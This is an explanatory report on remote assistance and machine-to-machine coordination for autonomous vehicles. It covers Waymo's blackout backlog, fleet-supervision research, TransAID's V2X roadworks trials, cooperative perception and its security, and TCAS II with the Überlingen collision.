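Waymo traced the backlog to confirmation checks that it had introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and that had worked in smaller outages. The company now marks regions that have lost power, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer questions. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out" about dark traffic lights, as quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

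Sending agents fewer questions reduces the overload at its source and takes effect immediately across the fleet, whereas extra agents have to be hired, trained and called in. But the cars will now cross more dark junctions without a human check. The taxi workers' filing repeats social media reports of Waymo cars driving through such junctions without stopping. These reports are weak evidence, but a company that removes a check should show that its cars did not need it. A mistaken regional instruction could also cause a common-cause error, because it would change the behaviour of every car that received it.

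Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It would probably have helped in December, when nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. But the alert and the regional marking only cover power cuts. After an earthquake, the cars might send questions about rubble, cracked roads or people walking in the street, and Waymo would need a more general limit on how many cars may be waiting for an answer before it takes them off the road.

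### Cars per agent

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The 70 include its US-based Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary questions. Because the service runs day and night, Waymo must employ several times as many people as it has on duty, not the 70 operators that KQED reported.

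This ratio may already be out of date. In *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, a post on a blog about driverless cars, Herger (2026) estimates the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. At that size, Waymo would need 93 to 105 agents on duty to keep the February ratio. With 70 agents, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles.

Neither ratio shows whether there are enough agents. If 3,000 vehicles each needed one minute of an agent's time every two hours, about 25 agents would be busy at any moment, and 70 would be plenty. But 70 could be too few if 800 of those vehicles drove into a blackout. A regulator would learn more from the longest wait during the busiest hour of the year than from the average number of vehicles per agent.

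At the March hearing, Jain described systems that add agents as demand rises. His colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. Moving agents from other cities helps with a local blackout, but helps less when a storm hits several cities at once.

### The hotline and the "avoid the area" notice

People outside the company also need to reach a person there, and in December they waited too long as well. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi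 risk in emergencies* (2025).

California has since set a 30-second limit for answering such calls. After answering, someone must still find the car and move it. Firefighters usually try hand signals first and then the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control to the crew, who then lose time fighting the fire while they drive the car out of the way.

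Keeping cars out of emergency scenes would be better. San Francisco tries to do this by sending "avoid the area" notices to driverless car companies. It sent two for the fire on 20 December, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo car blocked a fire service unit. The city doesn't say whether the car arrived before or after the first notice. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, the city sent several notices and made five calls totalling 38 minutes, but got an effective response only after the mayor sent a text message.

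The city's fire and emergency departments want these notices to go directly into Waymo's software. That seems right, since a notice that an employee has to read first can be delayed by the same overload as everything else. The software could close the streets around a fire to new trips within seconds, though it would need to authenticate the sender. The hotline would still be necessary because a notice cannot free a car that is already stuck. At the hearing, Cooper declined to commit Waymo to the change.

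The city also asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with each company's fleet, and exercises to test them. The exercises would be useful even if the plans were good, because Waymo's arrangements for dark traffic signals had worked until its agents received more requests than they could handle.

### Whom to help first

When there are too few agents, someone has to decide which car to answer next. The simplest rule is first come, first served, but an agent who follows it may spend a minute on a car parked at the kerb while another car blocks an ambulance.

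A better rule accounts for the harm each delay causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car at the kerb causes 1 unit of harm for every minute it waits, a car blocking a lane causes 10, and each answer takes a minute. The total harm is 1 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 if the person answering helps the kerb car first, and 10 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 12 if they help the blocking car first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a paper on software agents that share one person's attention, cites a 1956 scheduling result that covers the general case. If all answers take equally long and the askers can do nothing else while they wait, total harm is lowest when the requests with the highest harm per minute are answered first.

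However, cars do not always have to wait for an answer. The same paper considers agents that may find the missing information themselves after asking. At a dark junction, for example, traffic may thin out enough for a car to go. Its question should then leave the queue so that a person does not waste a minute on it.

The weights also depend on where other cars are. In the line on Broadway, answering the front car might have released ten vehicles, while answering the ninth would have released none. Smith suspects that companies lack good systems for sorting requests when there are too many to handle, and that treating each car as independent makes a jam harder to clear. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published how it ordered its requests that evening. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a type of triage system for operational problems.

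### What Fleet-DAgger tested

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies the same choice for robots that learn from the help they receive. In its setup, a group of people helps a much larger fleet of independent robots that all run the same software. A person can steer a robot remotely or carry out a "hard reset", such as setting a fallen robot back on its feet. The fleet's software learns from the steering, so help given to one robot can improve all of them.

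At each time step, the system allocates people as follows.

1. It gives every robot a priority score and sorts the robots by score.
2. A person who is in the middle of a reset finishes it. A person who is steering a robot continues for a set minimum time, which prevents constant switching.
3. After that time, the person stays if the robot still has high priority.
4. Each free person goes to the highest-priority robot that has no helper.
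5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The researchers' preferred scoring method gives priority to robots that need a reset, then to those whose software is most uncertain, then to those most likely to need a reset soon. But at the start of training, it ignores the robots that need a reset. The software is still poor, and a robot that someone has just picked up will probably fall again, so people do more good by demonstrating the task to a few robots.

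Hoque and colleagues measured success by "return on human effort". In simplified notation, for M people and N robots, it is

return = (M / N) × completed tasks / (1 + human time)

With 10 people and 100 robots, a fleet that completes 1,000 tasks using 99 units of human time scores 0.1 × 1,000 / (99 + 1) = 1. A fleet that completes 1,500 tasks using 299 units scores 0.5. A fleet that uses less human time can therefore score higher even if it completes fewer tasks. The measure also ignores how a stuck robot affects other people, which is a serious omission for street vehicles. The researchers recognise that in a dangerous setting the goal might instead be to minimise failures.

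The simulations had 100 robots and 10 supervisors and covered three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking and a robotic hand turning a cube. The preferred method completed the most tasks and achieved the highest return in all three, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. It also led to more resets in the cube task, because the hand kept dropping the cube and prompt resets gave it more chances to drop it again.

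The supervisors in these simulations were trained programs. When two real people helped four robot arms push small cubes around, the preferred method won by only a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which leaves the software uncertain in situations where it needs no help. A robotaxi company that ranked requests by uncertainty could likewise prioritize cars that need no help. In the model, all supervisors are also equally skilled, understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. Real remote agents have to look at a new scene each time, so the gain from clever allocation is probably smaller than in the simulations.

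### Sending each problem to the right person

Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *IIFL* (2023) extends the approach to supervisors who differ from one another. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, match each failure to a person. In their nursing-robot system, a remote operator can correct a bad grasp, but only someone in the room can pick up an object too big for the gripper.

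Their software keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A person scores 1 on an ability if the failure demands less than the lower estimate, and 0 if it demands more than the upper estimate. Between the two estimates, the score falls steadily. With estimates of 0.4 and 0.8, for example, a demand of 0.5 gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.75. The software combines these scores with the failure's urgency, the person's past speed and the share of the work they have already done. It then picks the person with the best total and later updates its estimates based on the result.

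In simulation, the pair of operators resolved 95% of failures in time, compared with 78% when the software assigned failures at random. Random assignment is easy to beat here because the local operator always finished in time, taking 10 to 50 seconds when the limit was never below 50. Sending every failure to the local operator would have resolved 100% of them, but it would also have taken people in the hospital away from other work, which the success rate doesn't measure.

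*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the number of requests. Its software compares a robot's progress with human demonstrations and calls for help when the robot strays too far from all of them. On four tasks with real robot arms, the detector was nearly 95% accurate, averaged over failed and successful runs. The system sends an idle operator to the earliest request, which is good enough here because an arm that stops partway through folding a towel blocks nobody. The researchers report that, over several rounds of retraining on people's corrections, the system needed less than half as much human intervention as earlier methods. In the queue calculation, retraining lengthens the driving time between questions, while false alarms shorten it.

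Research on when a robot should ask for help is still largely separate from research on which robot an operator should help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) leaves to future work the case where robots compete for an operator's limited attention. The two decisions affect each other, since a robot should ask less readily when many others are waiting.

### One person and a hundred robots

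People can oversee more machines if they direct groups instead of answering individual questions. The American military research agency DARPA explored this in its OFFSET programme, in which teams operated swarms of aircraft and ground robots at army training sites built to look like towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's swarm commander during the final field exercise.

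Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's overall workload from its cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. They conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 different robots on real missions.

That conclusion is reasonable for short missions with a trained commander, but it gives little support for assigning 100 taxis to one agent. The commander assigned tactics to groups of robots, and a mission can succeed even if some robots fail. A taxi company cannot abandon a car with a passenger inside. If 100 taxis each sent one agent a question every two hours, at random times, and each question took a minute to answer, the agent would be busy about 80% of the time even on a quiet day, and a single dark junction could create a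 queue.

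## Getting the missing information from other machines

A car does not have to wait for a person if another machine gives it the information it lacks. The Level 3 car approaching roadworks at 130 km/h calls its driver because it recognises the cones late and has no route past them. A radio message can solve both problems if it is accurate and arrives in time.

### How much time a warning gives

Suppose a message about a hazard sets out when the car is still a distance d away, and sending and processing it takes δ seconds. At speed v, the car then has

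t = d / v − δ

seconds left. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, a sensor that sees 200 metres gives 200 ÷ 36.1 = 5.5 seconds, ignoring processing. A message sent 1 kilometre ahead gives 27.7 seconds, or 26.7 if processing takes a second.

If the car has only 5.5 seconds before it reaches the cones, it cannot give its driver the usual 10 seconds to take over, and it must start braking within about one second to stop gently before them. A kilometre's warning lets it wait the full 10 seconds, stop if the driver never responds, and still have more than 450 metres to spare.

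Without messages, the timing of a takeover request depends on what the car already knows about the road. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates cars that hand back control at motorway roadworks. In the model, a car can request a takeover far enough ahead to allow for a set driving time plus the braking distance. With 10 seconds of driving and braking of 3 m/s², that is 578 metres at 130 km/h. The simulated car can follow this rule because the simulator contains the whole road, but a real car with 200-metre sensors needs a map or a message to know about the roadworks that early. Xu and colleagues also found that a larger share of automated cars reduced conflicts involving a single vehicle but made conflicts between vehicles more likely, so handbacks at roadworks affect other drivers too.

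A car a kilometre away is hard to reach by short-range radio. *Assessment of Traffic Management Procedures in Transition Areas* (Lücken and Schwamborn, 2021) simulated short-range V2X radio in detail. On the simulated motorway, cars could receive messages from more than 500 metres away, but with low probability, and reception improved within about 300 metres. A car at 130 km/h covers 300 metres in 8.3 seconds, so a transmitter at the cones would add less than 3 seconds to the warning the car's own sensors give. To give 28 seconds of warning, the transmitter would have to stand about 700 metres before the cones, or the message would have to travel another way, such as over the mobile phone network.

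### What TransAID tried

A European research project called TransAID worked on this problem from 2017 to 2021, according to TML's *TransAID*, a page by one of the partners. Its researchers designed five services that roadside equipment could offer to automated vehicles:

- a path past an obstacle
- advice on speed, spacing or lane
- separate lanes for automated and other vehicles
- directions to a safe place to stop if the driver does not take over
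- a staggered schedule, so that nearby cars do not all hand back control at the same place

The path service is the clearest example of a message that removes the reason for a handback. In the simulated scenario, roadworks close the two left lanes of a city street, and the authorities temporarily let cars use the bus lane on the right. An automated car may not detect that it can use the bus lane, so it would call its driver. The exchange with TransAID's equipment works as follows.

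1. A roadside unit 320 metres before the merging area broadcasts every two seconds that cars may use the bus lane.
2. The car adds this path to its plan and changes lane.
3. The car reports its own position and speed at least once a second.
4. A second roadside unit, where the lanes merge, advises cars in the bus lane to leave a larger gap if vehicles on their left need to move over.
5. A car that has no path when it gets within a set distance of the roadworks issues a takeover request.

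This works because the car lacks only permission and a route. A car that cannot steer reliably between cones would still need its driver, no matter how early it got the message.

Staggering takeover requests addresses a different problem. TransAID's researchers assumed that automated cars widen the gap in front of them before a handback. If many do so at the same spot, the traffic behind them has to brake. The roadside unit therefore gives each car its own place to issue the request, which spreads the handbacks out but does not prevent them.

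### What the simulations found

*Enhanced Traffic Management Procedures of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Transition Areas* (Maerivoet, Carlier and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project simulated traffic volumes from 35% to 92% of a road's capacity and three mixes of vehicles.

| Mix | Human-driven, no radio | Human-driven, with radio | Level 1 or 2, with radio | Level 3, with radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
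| 1 | 60% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The researchers ran each combination of mix and volume ten times, with different random traffic each time. They measured safety by counting the moments when time to collision fell below 3 seconds. The results below combine Lücken and Schwamborn's findings with the project's own summary in *Meta-analysis of the results* (Wijbenga, 2020).

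| Service | Handbacks and automatic stops | Dangerous moments | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path round roadworks by the bus lane | None in any run with simulated radio | 45–70% fewer | Unchanged |
| Speed advice where a slip road joins a motorway | Fewer handbacks | Fewer | Slightly better in the first version, worse in the second |
| Separate lanes where two motorways merge | No figure | More | About the same |
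| Stopping places before roadworks, later with lane advice | Fewer takeover requests in the later version, and stops moved out of the open lane | Fewer | Unchanged in the city, better on the motorway in the later version |
| Staggered handbacks on a motorway | Spread out | Fewer | Better |
| Staggered handbacks plus stopping places on a city street | More automatic stops | Fewer | Better |

The zero in the top row depends on the model's assumption that any car with a path could drive it. In the project's earlier simulations, the researchers had fixed the share of cars handing back control at 25%, even with path advice. When they let the cars respond to messages instead, every car received the path in time. The result shows that the radio link was good enough, but it doesn't test whether real cars can drive past real roadworks.

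On the city street, changing the time drivers had to take over led to more minimum-risk manoeuvres (automatic stops), but traffic was safer because many cars stopped in parking spaces instead of in the lane. An operator who counted only the automatic stops would have wrongly rejected the service. Some cars still stopped on the road, and the parking spaces could run out.

Separating the traffic failed because vehicles had to cut across one another to reach their assigned lanes. The second version of the merging service made joining the motorway safer but slowed traffic down, and Wijbenga treats the balance between safety and speed as a policy choice.

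The safety figures deserve some caution. Most of the dangerous moments occurred when one vehicle was following another, and Wijbenga acknowledges that the car-following model itself may have produced some of them. Little data on real handbacks was available to calibrate the driver models. The simulated cars also obeyed all advice immediately, and every simulated traffic mix had radios in at least 40% of vehicles.

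### From the simulator to the road

The project then tried its services with real vehicles, mostly on test tracks. *Infrastructure-Supported Cooperative Automated Driving in Transition Areas*, by Schindler, Coll-Perales and colleagues, describes two of these trials in detail.

One test took place in June 2020 on the A13 motorway near Rotterdam. Sensors in the road and a radar camera measured the traffic, and a roadside unit calculated which gap a car on the slip road could reach and at what speed, then sent the car this advice. The car merged in all nine runs without a simulated handback. Without the advice, the car requested a handback in 67% of nine runs on an emulator.

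This is weak evidence for automated driving, because the rules did not allow automation on that road, so human drivers followed the speed advice and imitated a cautious automated car. The comparison is also between a real motorway and an emulator, so the advice is not the only difference. Nine runs without a handback are also compatible with a true handback rate of up to about 28%, at 95% confidence. The trial does show that roadside equipment can measure live traffic, choose a gap and send useful advice in time.

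In the other trial, an automated car drove at 60 km/h on a former airfield at Griesheim, Germany, towards a zone where automation was forbidden. The driver deliberately never took over. The emergency lane beside the road was divided into 25-metre sections, some of which were occupied.

With a general warning, the car issued its takeover request 500 metres before the zone, waited 10 seconds and slowed to 20 km/h. It then parked in the section beside it if that was free, and otherwise stopped in the traffic lane. With individual advice, the roadside unit chose a free section and worked backwards from it to find where the car should issue the request. The car stopped safely in 12.5% of runs with the general warning and in all runs with individual advice.

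Schindler and colleagues report averages over 50 runs, but these runs used only eight layouts of free and occupied sections. With the general warning, the car always called its driver at the same point, so it presumably slowed down in nearly the same place each time, and the layout determined the result. The 12.5% is one layout in eight, so the trial is closer to eight independent tests than to 50. The general warning was also a weak baseline, because the car made no attempt to look for a free section further on. A car that could search for a space with its own sensors would probably have done better.

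A warning that automation must end soon gives the driver more time, while one that also identifies a free place to stop reduces the harm if the driver does nothing.

### Seeing through another machine's sensors

TransAID's path and speed advice came from equipment that had already interpreted the scene. In cooperative perception, machines exchange what they sense, and each receiver interprets the scene itself. For example, a car could use information from a camera across the street to detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry.

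Machines can share three kinds of data. Raw data, such as camera images or laser measurements, preserves the most detail but uses the most radio capacity. Learned features are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from an image. They are more compact, but the receiver's network must be able to interpret them, which is difficult if the cars come from different manufacturers. Detected objects are the most compact. The sender transmits a list such as "pedestrian, this position, this speed", so the receiver gets no information about anything the sender failed to detect.

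Sending a list of objects takes far less time than sending raw video. One of TransAID's roadside cameras recorded 30 images a second at 1,280 × 960 pixels. At 3 bytes a pixel, one second of uncompressed video is about 111 megabytes, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to send at the simulated radio's 6 megabits a second. A message listing 20 objects is 821 bytes (121 plus 35 for each object) and would take about a thousandth of a second. Compression would shrink the video considerably, but all the vehicles nearby share the same channel.

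Sharing objects involves several steps.

1. The sender measures where an object is relative to itself and records the time.
2. The receiver uses the sender's position and heading to convert this into its own coordinates.
3. It moves the object forward to allow for the age of the report. If a car was travelling at 30 metres a second and the report is 0.2 seconds old, the car should now be 6 metres further on.
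4. It decides whether the object is one that it has already detected or a new one.
5. If both machines have detected the object, it fuses the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

A common way to fuse two estimates, x₁ and x₂, is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error σ:

x = (x₁ / σ₁² + x₂ / σ₂²) / (1 / σ₁² + 1 / σ₂²)

If the car places a pedestrian at 40 metres with a typical error of 2 metres, and a roadside camera places the same pedestrian at 41 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, the fused estimate is 40.8 metres with a typical error of about 0.9 metres. This smaller error is justified only if the errors in the two measurements are independent.

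### Better detection and fewer collisions

Researchers often judge cooperative perception by how many objects it detects. This is a reasonable test of the sensors, but detecting an extra object helps a car only if it changes how the car drives. Detecting a child behind a lorry may prevent a crash, yet it may raise the score no more than detecting a parked car two streets away.

A closed-loop test comes closer to measuring safety because the driving software controls a simulated car and its mistakes affect what happens next. In *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a closed-loop simulator, V2Xverse, and a driving system, CoDriving, that shares the learned features most relevant to the route ahead. Compared with the best earlier system tested, CoDriving raised the overall driving score by 62.49% and reduced the rate of collisions with pedestrians by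 53.50%.

These are relative improvements in a simulator, and sharing may not account for all of the gain, because CoDriving differs from the system it was compared with in more than its use of messages. The pedestrian figure is still more informative than a detection score. TransAID's count of dangerous moments falls between the two, because it depends on how vehicles move but doesn't record crashes.

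### Asking another robot before a person

Robots can also ask one another for help. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) studies a team of robots that receives instructions in ordinary language. Each robot uses a language model to choose its next action and decides when to ask for help in much the same way as KnowNo, but it asks its teammates before it asks a person. The guarantee is that the whole team will complete its mission, at a chosen probability, provided the robots carry out their actions correctly.

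The ask-or-act calculation shows that asking a peer first can cost more than waiting for a human. Suppose the taxi at the cones would wait two minutes for a remote assistant. With the earlier invented costs, asking the assistant costs 5 + 2 × 20 = 45 dollars. Another taxi can answer at once for almost nothing, but it is wrong 1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the assistant. If an error costs 10,000 dollars, accepting the other taxi's answer adds 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 dollars to the expected loss, so waiting for the assistant is better.

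The result changes if the peer has better information. A taxi that has just driven past the cones can report that the lane beyond them was clear, which the assistant may be unable to see. But a taxi with only the same software and the same view of the worker is likely to make the same mistake as the machine that asked. A peer is therefore most useful as a source of new observations. If these don't settle the matter, the asking machine can pass them on to a person.

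### Late, lost and misplaced messages

Radio transmission is fast. In Lücken and Schwamborn's roadworks simulations, messages that arrived took about 2 milliseconds or less on average, and a car at 130 km/h moves 7 centimetres in 2 milliseconds. Processing is much slower. Wijbenga reports that some of TransAID's systems needed about a second to turn a camera image into advice, and in that time the same car moves 36 metres.

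Even a short delay in a message can make a car drive abruptly. In a test-track trial with a queue at a motorway exit, the roadside unit stood too far downstream, and some information reached the car late. The car then changed lane sharply and braked suddenly. Messages can also cause problems by arriving early. In another trial, a car received a message about a blocked lane before a human could have seen the blockage. The car changed lane immediately, although it might have been better for traffic to merge at the blockage.

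The order in which messages arrive also matters. On the test track, one roadside unit sent both the roadworks warning and the path through the bus lane, so the car never called its driver. Wijbenga notes that at higher speeds, or if the car's map already showed the roadworks, the car might issue a takeover request before it learned of the path.

Messages can also fail to arrive. In the busiest city simulation, more than 90% arrived only at distances up to 100 metres. Sending a message several times helps. If each copy has a 50% chance of arriving, the probability that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, although a lorry that blocks one copy may block them all. In early simulations of the staggered schedule, the roadside unit sent some advice only once, and losing it disrupted the traffic plan. The researchers recommended confirming that such advice had arrived, but proposed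 acknowledgements only for critical messages because replies from every car would crowd the channel.

Even a message that arrives on time can put an object in the wrong place. If the sender misjudges its heading by 1 degree, an object 100 metres away shifts sideways by 1.7 metres, about half a lane. The receiver may then brake for a car that is actually in the next lane, or count one car as two. If both machines can see the same fixed object, such as a parked lorry, the receiver can correct the error by comparing the two reported positions. Senders should also include how uncertain their position is, so that a receiver can ignore a report too imprecise to use.

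### Too few vehicles with radios

The benefit of direct messages between vehicles grows slowly at first as more vehicles get radios. If 10% of vehicles have a compatible radio, two vehicles that meet can exchange messages only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The taxi at the cones and the oncoming van would almost always have to manage without these messages.

Hazards that last longer are easier to learn about from other vehicles. On the A13 during the trial, about 20 vehicles passed in each lane every minute. If 5% of them had radios and could report roadworks, the chance of at least one report from a single lane would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% within a minute and over 99% within five minutes. A small share of vehicles with radios is therefore enough to map roadworks, but not to negotiate with a particular van, because that van would need a radio itself. With a roadside unit, no equipped vehicle has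 to pass first, but the car that needs the information must still have a receiver.

Cars with radios also vary in what they send. The Golf that Volkswagen launched in 2019 came with V2X radio as standard in Europe, for exchanging vehicle status and warnings about local hazards. Cooperative perception requires a car to also share the objects it detects, and TransAID's individual advice needed extensions to the standard messages. A car that exchanges only status and warnings can call its driver earlier, but it cannot rely on them for a path that makes the call unnecessary.

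### False reports

A car that accepts information from unfamiliar machines can be misled. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true, because the sender may be malicious or have a faulty sensor.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, found that a vehicle taking part in cooperative perception could share false data to make others detect an object that was not there or miss one that was. The attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated scenarios. As a defence, honest vehicles compared their views of the same area and looked for contradictions, which detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

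That protection is useful, but if one report in 1,000 is false, these rates mean that only about 3% of alarms would point to a real attack. A sensible response is to disregard the suspect report and drive more cautiously. Braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous and would give attackers another way to disrupt traffic.

The defence also depends on more than one machine seeing the same place. TransAID's researchers found that vehicles could cut the load on the radio channel by 20% to 60% by not repeating objects that a neighbour had just reported. But this also removes some of the duplicate reports that could reveal a false one. Vehicles should probably keep sending duplicate reports of objects that would affect someone's next manoeuvre and drop the rest.

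A car should decide how much evidence it needs based on what a message would make it do. Falsely reporting that a lane is closed usually just delays the car, provided it slows gently, but a false report that a lane is clear can send it into oncoming traffic. The car can therefore act on a single unconfirmed warning, but it should require a trusted sender and check the path with its own sensors before it crosses a centre line or enters a bus lane.

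## Agreeing with other machines on who does what

The taxi at the cones and the oncoming van both plan to use the same gap in traffic, and sharing more sensor data won't settle which should go. They need a rule that gives each vehicle a different role, and they must apply it to the same facts.

Airliners have used such a rule since the 1990s. Their Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, warns pilots when another aircraft is on course to come dangerously close, and tells them to climb, descend or level off. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two units make sure they don't send both crews the same way. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, reports that at least 25,000 aircraft carry the system.

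### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS II is a last resort for when route planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It does not rely on ground equipment. An encounter runs roughly as follows.

1. The unit sends a radio query, normally once a second. The other aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers automatically, replies with its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance.
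2. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach.
3. When that time falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the unit announces "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet.
4. At between 15 and 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilots. To choose its direction, the unit projects a climb and a descent, assumes that the pilots take 5 seconds to react, and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance.
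5. It then chooses the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance.
6. It sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction, and repeats it at least once a second.
7. It reassesses the advisory every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse it.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fifth step with an aircraft that needs 400 feet of vertical distance and whose unit has already selected the downward direction. Not climbing would leave less than 400 feet. Descending at 1,500 feet a minute would be enough, so the unit doesn't call for 2,500.

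TCAS II uses time because a fixed distance would give much less warning at high closing speeds than at low ones. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they are 8.75 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they meet. If one is catching the other at 60 knots, they are less than 0.6 nautical miles apart at the same point. When the closing speed is very low, the estimated time stays long even if the aircraft are side by side, so TCAS II also reacts to any aircraft within a minimum distance.

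Moving in opposite directions matters because the aircraft have so little time to separate. If two aircraft are level at the same altitude and one begins climbing at 1,500 feet a minute after a 5-second delay, it gains about 700 feet in 35 seconds. If the other descends in the same way, they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If both climb in the same way, they remain at the same altitude as each other.

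Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other and chooses a direction, and the other must take the opposite one. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower 24-bit address then keeps its choice, and the other reverses. The rule is arbitrary, but both units can apply it immediately and get the same answer. It depends on every transponder having a different address. EUROCONTROL mentions rare reports of aircraft with a wrongly programmed address, and a unit ignores any aircraft that appears to have the same address as its own.

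EUROCONTROL concedes that "coordination" is a misleading word for this, because the units don't negotiate. One transmits its intended manoeuvre, and the other chooses a compatible one. Katz and colleagues describe an alternative in which the aircraft pool all their measurements and compute the best joint action. That could give better manoeuvres, but it needs more communication and computing and is difficult when the measurements are uncertain. With half a minute left, a simple message that both units interpret the same way seems the better choice.

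The exchange is also often unnecessary. In 80% of the advisories EUROCONTROL analysed, only one of two equipped aircraft received an instruction. Often the first crew's response removes the danger before the other unit has to issue an instruction.

### How much risk it removes

Researchers usually express the benefit as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

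A ratio of 0% would mean that the system prevents every collision, and 100% that it makes no difference. The ratio includes collisions that the system causes, for example by sending an aircraft into the path of a third aircraft that the system hasn't detected.

Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS II reduces the risk about 8-fold (a risk ratio of 12.5%) if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (1.6%) if both have it and both crews respond. A European study estimates about a 20-fold reduction (4.9%) for the current version, 7.1. The results differ because the studies model different traffic and pilots. The European figure also covers only the decision rules, not surveillance faults.

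Real collisions are too rare to check these numbers directly. The rate for passenger jets has fallen almost 100-fold since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours, while jet traffic has grown eightfold. TCAS II probably accounts for some of the drop, but radar, training and procedures also improved over the same period.

All the modelled benefits depend on pilots following the advisories. As a rough illustration, suppose that one crew fails to respond in a tenth of encounters, and that those encounters are as risky as if only one aircraft had the system. The average risk ratio would be 0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 2.7%, compared with 1.6% if every crew responded. Even this estimate is optimistic, because an aircraft whose crew ignores its advisory still sends the other aircraft a direction to avoid. EUROCONTROL warns that such an aircraft can therefore be more dangerous than one with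 no system.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS II. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. The sequence below follows FlightGlobal journalist Learmount's account of the flight recorder and radio timelines.

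| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend. They begin within 7 seconds but don't acknowledge the instruction |
| 36 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeys at once, while the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 8 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
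| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. Of these, 69 were on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

The machines had agreed on a plan that would probably have worked. The controller didn't know about it, because the units send their instructions only to the pilots. The Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were following theirs, but he did not register the message. His own instruction for the Tupolev to descend was also reasonable, since it would have been safe if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because the Tupolev followed the controller while the Boeing followed its unit, so both aircraft descended.

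The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when the contrary advisory arrived, and then heard the controller repeat his order. EUROCONTROL notes that pilots in this position may assume the controller knows everything and has the better solution. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators criticised ambiguity on this point in the international procedures, which national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted differently. They also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, over its training and safety management.

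A similar conflict had nearly caused a far larger disaster the year before. Near Yaizu in Japan, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend just as the aircraft's TCAS II issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller, while the other aircraft, a DC-10, descended on its own system's instruction. Both crews swerved at the last moment after seeing each other. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

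### Who outranks whom

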